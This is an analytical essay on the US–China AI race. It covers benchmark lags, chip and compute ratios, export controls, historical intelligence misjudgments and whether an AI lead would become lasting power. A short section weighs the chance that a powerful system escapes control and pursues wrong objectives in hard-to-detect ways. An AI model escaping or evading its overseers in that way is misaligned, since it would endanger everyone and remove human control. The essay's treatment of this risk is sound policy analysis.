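Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, again did better on its maker's tests than on the governments'. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) called it practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model. In the 35 benchmark comparisons Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 in 30 but Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 in only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). AISI and CAISI then tested the model together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed.

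The latest figures are close to the old average. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 27 November 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 and a Mozilla estimate of three to six months for open models. Ahmed also warns that the lag might grow to nine months, but that is a projection. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from around the start of December, gives six and a half months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an overview on an investment website, credits the same number to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that worked from Epoch AI's index. The three articles' figures of six to seven months probably share a source, so their agreement adds little evidence.

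A reasonable central estimate is that Chinese models overall lag American ones by six or seven months. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, put the lag at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking, because AISI found that it narrowed on cyber tasks, while Epoch AI found that it widened slightly for open-weight models.

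### The trouble with percentages

Many headlines give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. The 2.7% American lead in Stanford's AI Index for March 2026 comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. Heffernan gives the underlying ratings as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model.

Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means that voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small lead, but expressing it as a percentage of the rating is almost meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6%, even though voters' preferences hadn't changed. Arena also measures which answers people like, and many of the questions they ask are too easy to separate two very good models.

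Other rankings give other percentages. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% by October. Such a fall is some evidence that China is catching up, but it can also happen because both countries' models are approaching full marks on the same tests, which limits how far ahead either can be.

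### What a lag of months amounts to

A lag of a few months matters more when the frontier is moving faster. Suppose the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. A model four months behind can then complete tasks half as long as the leading model can. For a seven-month lag the ratio is 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, so if the best American model can do a job that takes a person ten hours, a Chinese model seven months behind can do one that takes about three.

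If progress slowed so that each doubling took eight months, a Chinese model with the same relative ability would be fourteen months behind. The lag in months can therefore grow or shrink without any change in how capable Chinese models are relative to American ones.

None of these figures measures military power. The tests cover single models working on software, mathematics or simulated networks, and AISI's networks have no active defenders. An armed force also needs enough chips to run thousands of copies, links to its sensors and weapons, and officers who know when to trust the output. A country could be seven months behind on benchmarks but ahead in all these respects, or level on benchmarks but unable to use its models in the field. The tests also leave out any classified systems in either country. The second premise concerns the separate question of whether a lead of several months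 would matter strategically.

The lag limits how far American labs could slow down without losing the lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Taken literally, the lag means that Chinese labs would reach today's frontier six or seven months after a complete American halt. They would probably take longer, because they would have no newer American models to distil. An American slowdown is still the most easily imagined way for China to take the lead in the next year or two, and Washington could avoid such a slowdown without doing anything to China.

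### Chips, electricity, people and users

Over a longer period, a Chinese lead would have to come from better resources or better use of them. The American advantage is largest in compute. 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly sixteen to one, while Epoch AI attributes 72% of the compute added since 2022 to America and 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Heffernan describes the sixteenfold figure as an advantage in training compute, which may explain the difference. He also reports the Institute for Progress's calculation that an advantage of that size should alone produce a lead of about thirteen months, and that distillation closes roughly half of that lead.

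Chinese spending is not growing fast enough to close that gap soon. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections for 2026 of about $764 billion in capital spending by five American technology companies and $102 billion by China's largest. He puts the growth rates at roughly 76% and a little over 80%, so the ratio would barely change from one year to the next.

China is making many more chips than it used to. Chan (2026) told Congress that domestic chips took 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller rival, planned to make 500,000. Those totals overstate China's computing power, since each chip does less than Nvidia's best. Huawei compensates by wiring hundreds of its chips into one machine, which uses more electricity than Nvidia's chips would for the same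 work.

The main obstacle is manufacturing. Chinese foundries cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they print fine circuits in several passes with older ones, which ruins many chips and makes the rest expensive. They hope to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. If they succeed, the compute ratio could start to move in China's favour. That ratio is more useful than benchmark results for forecasting a Chinese lead.

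China is clearly ahead in electricity, generating about twice as much as the United States. Qian replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity, and that more power cannot make up for a lack of chips. Cheap electricity helps China run inefficient chips. It would matter much more if China's chip shortage ended, because the United States might not be able to connect new data centres to the grid as quickly as China.

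Measures of talent favour China in some ways and America in others. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. But many of the best leave and do not come back. In a study Qian cites, 87 of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. She adds that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and that a shortage of chips gives their researchers less room to try out ideas. The American advantage in talent depends partly on visas, so a hostile immigration policy could reduce it.

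The Chinese approach has done best in adoption. Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's models. Price is a big part of the reason. In a test El Financiero described, seven models built the same online coffee shop, and most of the results worked. The job cost $48.99 with Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, though a cheap OpenAI model did it for $4.35. One San Francisco start-up cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model.

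Although their models are popular, the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, because it is hard to charge for models that people can download free. China is strong in robotics. The manufacturer Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chan doubts that American firms could increase production as easily. He considers Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving cars, however.

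The argument from a Chinese lead is about frontier models, and robots, downloads and electricity do little to make those models more capable. An official who cites Chinese robots therefore hasn't shown that China is about to reach AGI. Robots, downloads and electricity may still turn out to matter more to national power than a few points on a benchmark.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and want it in factories, hospitals and government offices. He pointed to the 2017 national AI plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative, which both aim to put AI to use across the economy. He said policymakers are not aiming for AGI. China does have a crash programme that he compares to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to make the country self-sufficient in chips.

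CNAS is less definite. It considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that the best account is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. This is a sensible reading, since Beijing publishes many plans without explaining which it cares about most and may change its mind.

Some Chinese labs, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want AGI. Their goals may matter more than the government's, because OpenAI built ChatGPT with private money and without a government programme, while most politicians were paying attention to other things. A Chinese company could likewise reach AGI without an order from Beijing, but it would need a great deal of compute, which Chinese companies lack. The government could ease that shortage by pooling chips, as CSIS expects it to.

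The best evidence indicates that some Chinese companies want AGI but the government mostly wants something else. This weakens the claim that the United States is already in a race with the Chinese state. It weakens the first premise less, because that premise is about what China could do, and a government can change its goals much faster than it can build chip factories. The factories China is building now would be useful for either goal.

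### The missile gap and the first Soviet bomb

American officials have both underestimated and overestimated a rival's progress before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A 1958 American intelligence estimate allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap" that this seemed to imply. The first successful spy satellites flew that August, and by September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was probably about four. The United States already had dozens of missiles, so the gap was in its favour.

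American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so finding no missiles in the photographs didn't rule out missiles elsewhere. Analysts instead based their estimates on what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow chose to. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged them by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates.

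Some claims about Chinese AI have the same fault. Qian complains that American commentators mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. Treating China's total electricity supply as computing power is one such mistake. A lab's own benchmark scores, wherever the lab is, also deserve some of the scepticism that Khrushchev's claims about missile production did.

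The Soviet atomic bomb is the best counter-example. In July 1949 American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August. A CIA paper of 20 September still gave the old forecast, although an American aircraft had picked up radioactive traces of the explosion more than two weeks earlier. Analysts had underestimated the Soviet uranium supply, and they did not know how much Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on from the American project. That information spared the Soviet designers much of the hard work, and they largely copied the Nagasaki bomb.

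The early arrival of the Soviet bomb should worry anyone who feels safe with a lead of seven months, because a rival that can copy may catch up much sooner than expected. But the Soviet Union still tested its first bomb four years after the American test of 1945, and so did not get ahead. The Soviet bomb is good evidence that China might match an American system early, but much weaker evidence that China might build the decisive system first.

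Secrecy is also a smaller problem for AI than it was for Soviet missiles, at least so far. American testers can download most of the best Chinese models within days or weeks of their release and run them on their own machines. They can't see unreleased Chinese models or the full stock of chips, including smuggled ones, and a secret government project would be hard to detect. American labs hold back models too, so the missing information could favour either country.

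A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by saying in advance what would count as evidence. Several Chinese releases in a row within two months of the frontier on unpublished tests would be a good reason to expect a Chinese lead. So would a sharp rise in China's output of advanced chips, or signs that Beijing was gathering chips for a single lab. If none of these appears, the forecaster should lower the estimated chance of a Chinese lead, and not treat their absence as proof that China is hiding something.

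## Whether a lead in AI would become lasting power

The argument from a Chinese lead works only if a lead in AI brings power that rivals cannot later take back. People who believe this tend to support harsher measures. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's crisis exercises who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response.

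### How a short lead could become permanent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant a set of advantages sufficient for whoever holds them to "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma's 2026 RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*).

The argument that a lead would become lasting power starts with the automated research that Aschenbrenner forecast, in which copies of an AI system find better algorithms and the lab uses those to train still better AI researchers. A rival six months behind would not yet have automated researchers, so the leader's advantage would grow. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons and hacking capabilities that the rival could not counter, and use those to stop anyone else from building a comparable system. Without this last step, the rival would probably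 build one too, only later.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, including hacking that cripples much of an enemy's armed forces, swarms of autonomous drones, new weapons of mass destruction, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. He also thinks economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year, which would make the leader's economy far larger than any rival's within ten years.

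If AI research accelerates enough, all the later steps become easier. If it doesn't, the rival will probably have a similar system before the leader has finished building its weapons. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about research, for which there is now some evidence.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. More capable AI makes research more productive, but each further improvement is usually harder to find than the one before. Acceleration sustains itself only if the first effect outweighs the second:

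return to research × research gained from better AI × AI improvement gained from better algorithms > 1

Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, that adds roughly seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Labs have had to triple their research effort every year to get this gain. For this progress to sustain itself, the seven points would have to triple research effort without new staff or chips, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

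Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently added about 9% to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, a year's seven points would multiply research effort by 1.9, well short of the threefold increase needed.

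Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. Research also needs chips, so faster engineers do not speed it up in proportion. Technical workers in a 2026 survey by METR, an AI testing organisation, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true gain is twofold, the same calculation gives about 4% per point.

But the gain per point is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. The calculation is decent evidence that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028, since an increase from 9% to 15% is not large relative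 to the uncertainty in these figures.

Forecasters differ a great deal on how likely AI progress is to accelerate. In August 2025 a panel of experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is of a different event, and an AI that can build its successor would not necessarily set off an acceleration.

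The most likely obstacle is a shortage of chips. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A million automated researchers would not be very useful without machines to test their ideas on. Cunningham and colleagues add that some of the best algorithmic improvements only help in very large training runs, so a lab that discovered them might still have to wait for hardware. China has far fewer chips, so automated research would be less likely to widen a Chinese lead than an American one.

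AI progress could also accelerate unevenly, with very fast improvement at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and slow improvement at running a factory or planning a military campaign. A country with that kind of lead could be far better than its rivals at hacking but have little advantage in commanding its forces.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two complications. Acceleration can begin before it shows in the results, so a government that waits for clear signs might notice late. Improvements that spread between organisations can also make the whole field accelerate when no single lab could do so alone. The leader and its rivals would then speed up together, and the lead might not widen.

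### The same six-month lead at two speeds

Imagine two labs, one six months behind the other, that follow exactly the same path without copying or sabotaging each other. Under steady progress, the amount of useful work their AI can do doubles every 12 months. Under accelerating progress, the first doubling takes 12 months and each one after that takes 20% less time than the one before, so the leader has made this many doublings after *t* months:

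log(1 − *t*/60) / log(0.8)

The follower's total is the same formula with *t* − 6 in place of *t*. The table gives the leader's ability as a multiple of the follower's.

| Months since the leader began | Steady progress | Accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 36 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 48 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 54 | 1.4 | 8.6 |

The follower is six months behind in every row, but the multiple grows because more progress fits into the same six months. The formula gives infinite ability at month 60, so something has to slow the labs before then.

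Suppose the leader runs short of chips at month 48 and goes back to one doubling a year. The follower reaches the same point at month 54, and the leader's multiple falls from 3.5 to 1.4. If copying left the follower only three months behind at month 48, the multiple at that point would be 2.0 instead of 3.5. In this example, acceleration gives the leader a temporary advantage, which becomes lasting power only if the leader does something irreversible before the advantage shrinks.

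A lead could also last if its economic benefits helped the leader extend it. Sytsma models two blocs in which better AI leads to wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. He ran 4,000 simulations with different assumptions and head starts of 3 to 24 months. With a six-month head start, the two blocs converged in just over a fifth of the simulations. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

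These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma chose his assumptions at random from wide ranges. About five-eighths of the simulations included the assumption that a technological gap widens by itself. Those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps, while only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so produced one. The model is good evidence of how much depends on self-reinforcing research, but it provides little evidence about whether such research will happen.

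Sytsma also simulated a follower that tries to hold the leader back by restricting its access to chips and other hardware once the leader is five times as rich. A medium-strength effort prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only 6% of the cases with it. Restrictions worked better when they began earlier. These results complicate the China-lead argument, because restrictions worked worst in the scenario that most worries its supporters, and acting earlier means acting on less evidence.

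### The five mechanisms in the CNAS report

CNAS writes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". Its report lists five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, military capabilities, loss of control and downstream political effects.

Faster economic growth could give the leader a very large advantage, but only over time. If the leader's economy grew by 30% a year and the follower's by 3%, the leader's relative size would increase tenfold in ten years. If the follower adopted AGI after two years and then grew just as fast, the increase would stop at about 1.6-fold. The size of the lasting advantage depends much more on how long the follower takes to adopt AGI than on who had it first.

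A government that controlled the chatbots people use for news and advice could influence the information those people get, for example by tilting answers about Taiwan. Users can switch to another chatbot in minutes, so this power looks fairly easy to lose. It would last longer where one country had supplied the whole digital network. CNAS wants the US government to limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries alternatives compatible with democracy.

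New military capabilities are the most likely source of a sudden change. Cyber weapons could come first because they are software, whereas even the best-designed drones and missile interceptors have to be manufactured. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. If it mainly spread those capabilities, more enemies could hurt the leading country, and its lead would be worth less.

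Large-scale loss of control over AI could harm the leader as much as anyone else. AI's political effects could also weaken the leader. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society because it fears for social cohesion at home and abroad. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A country could lead in AI but be unable to build enough data centres to use it, or use it and then spend years dealing with the resulting unemployment.

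### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain lasting power more by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy than by inventing it first or dominating the industry that makes it. One of his main cases is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial power.

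Germany had the more impressive science. An English student, William Perkin, discovered the first successful synthetic dye in 1856, but German companies such as BASF and Bayer built large research laboratories, and by 1914 German firms made almost nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes. Anyone who judged national power by the most advanced new industry would have expected Germany to become the leading power.

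The United States did better with machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts precisely. American factories used them to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and solutions that worked in one industry soon spread to the next. American engineers agreed on standard screw threads, so parts from different factories fitted together, and new colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. According to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, the American share of world manufacturing rose from about 15% in 1880 to 32% in 1913, while Germany's rose from about 9% to 15%.

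We can't isolate the effect of diffusion in this case, because the United States also had more land, more natural resources and a faster-growing population. Germany's lead in chemistry also helped it fight on for years in the First World War. When the British blockade cut off the Chilean nitrate that Germany needed for explosives, German factories replaced it with ammonia made from nitrogen in the air. But Germany still lost to countries with more total resources, and the United States seized German chemical patents and built up its own dye industry.

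The best reply to Ding is that AGI might supply the engineers needed to spread it, whereas machine tools spread slowly because people had to learn to use them. A government could also use a cyber weapon without waiting for the technology to spread through the economy. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will take as long to spread as machine tools did. But they don't make inventing AGI first more important than putting it to use, because a follower with a similar system a few months later could spread it just as quickly.

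*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superintelligence could upset the balance of power, but it accepts part of Ding's point by treating the successful adoption of AI as a determining factor in national strength. If that is right, Washington should worry less about which country has the best model in a given month and more about how many factories, hospitals and military units use a good one. China might do well by that measure because its government emphasises adoption, although Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. Destroying the data centre where China trains its best model would do little to reduce a lead in adoption.

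### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related objection about timing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and changes in how people work. The last stage happens only as fast as organisations can change. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor did little until they had also redesigned the building and the work inside it.

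Safety concerns slow adoption further. American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers who checked it at one hospital system found that it missed two-thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. A model that does well on a test can still fail with real patients, so hospitals, armies and power companies have good reason to be slow to trust one.

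So far the economic evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. If firms take ten years to adopt a technology, a country that gets it seven months early has little time to gain from being first.

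The reply is that slow adoption in places like hospitals doesn't hold back AI labs. The labs are adopting their own models very quickly, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests, and the process that might widen a lead happens inside them. An armed force that feared defeat would also accept risks that a hospital would not. Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a lead would quickly bring economic dominance, but a weaker one to the claim that it would bring a sudden advantage in hacking. A government would still need to turn that advantage into lasting power, against an opponent with nuclear weapons.

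### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate to Russia on the matters Russia cares about most, because Russia could respond with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, expect the same limit to apply to a lead in AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they argue that no state could completely dominate a rival that kept a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. An attacker could try to remove that ability by destroying every weapon, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or shooting down the missiles.

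Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. But the ocean is enormous, many of the sensors would have to be in waters the enemy patrols, and the enemy could play recordings of submarines as decoys. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous. An attacker with an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines would have only about a 60% chance of destroying all ten.

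Missiles on trucks, which Russia and China both have, look more vulnerable. Satellites and other sensors probably already collect more data than analysts can examine, and AI is good at sorting through images. Narrowing down where the missiles are would also let the attacker use fewer warheads. But the defender has some cheap countermeasures, including nets over roads, decoys and faster trucks, and none of them requires AI as good as the attacker's.

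Missile defence is difficult for different reasons. A defender has less than 30 minutes to find and hit warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, possibly hidden among decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but the defender would still have to build the interceptors, and rivals would see this and build more missiles.

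Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten an enemy's command networks. But an attacker couldn't test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and might face retaliation even if the software worked. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to launch a response automatically. Lawfare points out that bombs and missiles can work with 1950s technology, which gives a hacker less to attack.

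Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues more broadly that cyber power would not be decisive. It notes that no cyberattack has disabled a whole society, even during the war in Ukraine, and claims that AGI would have no reliable way into computers isolated from outside networks. That last claim is a little too strong, because the Stuxnet worm reached such computers at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB stick. But getting into one plant is far easier than disabling an entire nuclear force at once.

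However, AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change the situation by the mid-2030s. A blog post by pimpale, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, explains how several imperfect improvements could work together. Suppose a first strike destroyed 95% of a rival's 1,000 warheads, and missile defences then stopped 90% of the remaining 50. Neither would be enough alone, but together they would let only five warheads through. Those five could still kill millions of people, and the attacker would not know whether its estimates were right until after the attack.

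Lalwani accepts that a very fast take-off in AI could change the answer, since the defender might have no time to respond. Defenders have been vulnerable for short periods before. The US Navy was surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, though never good enough to make a first strike safe. Rivals might also attack a state that seemed close to being able to strike without retaliation, because they expected to be defenceless later.

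Because of geography, China would need a larger lead in AI to threaten the American nuclear deterrent than the United States would need to threaten China's. American submarines can sail straight into the open ocean from either coast, whereas Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters that the US Navy could watch.

A secure deterrent would not protect everything the United States values. China could still gain influence over other countries, set the terms of trade or win a limited conflict while American submarines stayed hidden. Those losses would be serious, but much smaller than world domination. Using them in place of world domination in the threshold calculation lowers D, the harm to be avoided, and weakens the case for risking a war with China.

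### If nobody controls the system

The argument so far assumes that the country that builds a very powerful AI system would control it. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried about systems that pursue the wrong objectives in ways that are hard to detect. If a Chinese system escaped control, Beijing would not gain lasting power from it. Americans would be in danger, but an American system that escaped control would put them in the same danger.

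This changes the case for racing. Let p be the chance that the first very powerful system escapes control, and L the harm that would do. Let q be the chance that China builds it first, and D the harm of a Chinese lead if the system stays under control. The expected harm to the United States is then

p × L + (1 − p) × q × D

In another invented example, L is ten times D, p is 10% and q is 30%. An American sprint cuts q to 20% but leaves less time for testing. The sprint reduces the expected harm only if it raises p by less than about 0.9 percentage points. The result would be more favourable to the sprint for someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely, or not much worse than Chinese dominance. Aschenbrenner expects a comfortable lead to allow time for safety work, which is a good reason to want one, but the leader would have to slow down to get the benefit.

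Sabotaging a Chinese project would not remove the danger if American labs went on to build the same kind of system. It would help if the Chinese project was much more careless than the American ones, or if the United States used the extra time to work on safety. It could make things worse if Chinese researchers rebuilt in secret and in a hurry. So the best reason to stop a project would be that it was reckless, whether or not it was ahead, and China would have just as good a reason to stop a reckless American project.

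Limits on both countries would deal with this danger better than an attack by one on the other, if each could check that the other was complying. The limits would also have to cover private companies, because stopping China would not end the race between American labs. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between the superpowers and one between a handful of companies.

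*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare defences against enemy weapons that use AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. These preparations could help against a Chinese attack, and some might also help against a system that had escaped from an American lab.

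## What export controls have done since 2022

Export controls are the only one of the four measures that Washington has openly used against Chinese AI, so there are four years of results to judge. The results are messy because Washington has rewritten the rules almost every year and Chinese companies have found ways around most versions. Since 2025 Beijing has also been turning away chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell, which makes it hard to say whose policy is holding Chinese AI back.

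### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, ranks chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). Most of the work in running an AI model consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. MacTOPS is the number of these steps, in trillions, that a chip can do each second. The formula doubles it, because each step is two operations, and multiplies by the length of the numbers in bits:

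TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Nvidia's H100 can do about 495 trillion steps a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. It discourages sellers from replacing one big chip with several small ones that each stay under the TPP limit. The H100's processor covers 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.

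Since October 2023, the main control has applied to any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92, according to the Compute Law Blog. A lower tier covers slower chips, generally those with a TPP of at least 2,400.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Under the 2023 thresholds |
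|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 | Just above the main line |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19 | 3,350 | Far above |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19 | 4,800 | Far above |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Just below the lower tier |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall 32 points below the lower tier. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's chart book, rounds its TPP to 2,400 and gives the H200 15,800, which makes the H200 six to seven times as powerful on this measure. But TPP leaves out memory. Much of the time a model takes to write an answer is spent moving data from memory, and the H20 does this faster than the H100. A chip with a low TPP can therefore be quite good at running models, even if it is poor for training them.

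BIS also controls the machines that make chips. Its October 2022 rules covered American equipment for making more advanced processors and memory, and Japan and the Netherlands, where the other leading toolmakers are based, later agreed to similar limits. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, so it can forbid TSMC, in Taiwan, to make an advanced chip for Huawei. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. China has struggled to make these stacks, and some experts consider their supply the tightest limit on Huawei's production.

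### Four years of changes

The first rules, in 2022, applied only to chips that passed the TPP line and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second without changing the processors, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it had given industry little notice of the 2022 rules because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips. But by the time BIS dropped the link test in 2023, Nvidia had been selling China nearly full-strength chips for most of a year.

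The next concern was that Chinese customers could get chips through other countries or use chips located there. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let eighteen close partners buy chips freely, limited sales to most other countries, and normally barred sales to China, Russia and a few others. It would also have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it had no replacement ready.

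The Trump administration also reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip. It required a licence for the chip in April 2025, said in July that it would allow sales, and agreed to them in August in return for 15% of the proceeds. Beijing then raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. During the same period, BIS imposed a licence requirement on chip-design software and withdrew it less than two months later, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. This is the clearest case so far of Chinese retaliation undoing an American control.

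President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China took effect on 15 January 2026. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS decides case by case whether to license chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An exporter may send China at most half as many of a given chip as it has sold to American users. An independent American laboratory must test a sample first, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

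The chips come from Taiwan, so a 25% import tariff applies when they pass through the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects its share this way. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, complained to Congress in June 2026 that the H20 and H200 decisions had made American policy less clear, even though the administration's own AI plan called for denying advanced compute to adversaries.

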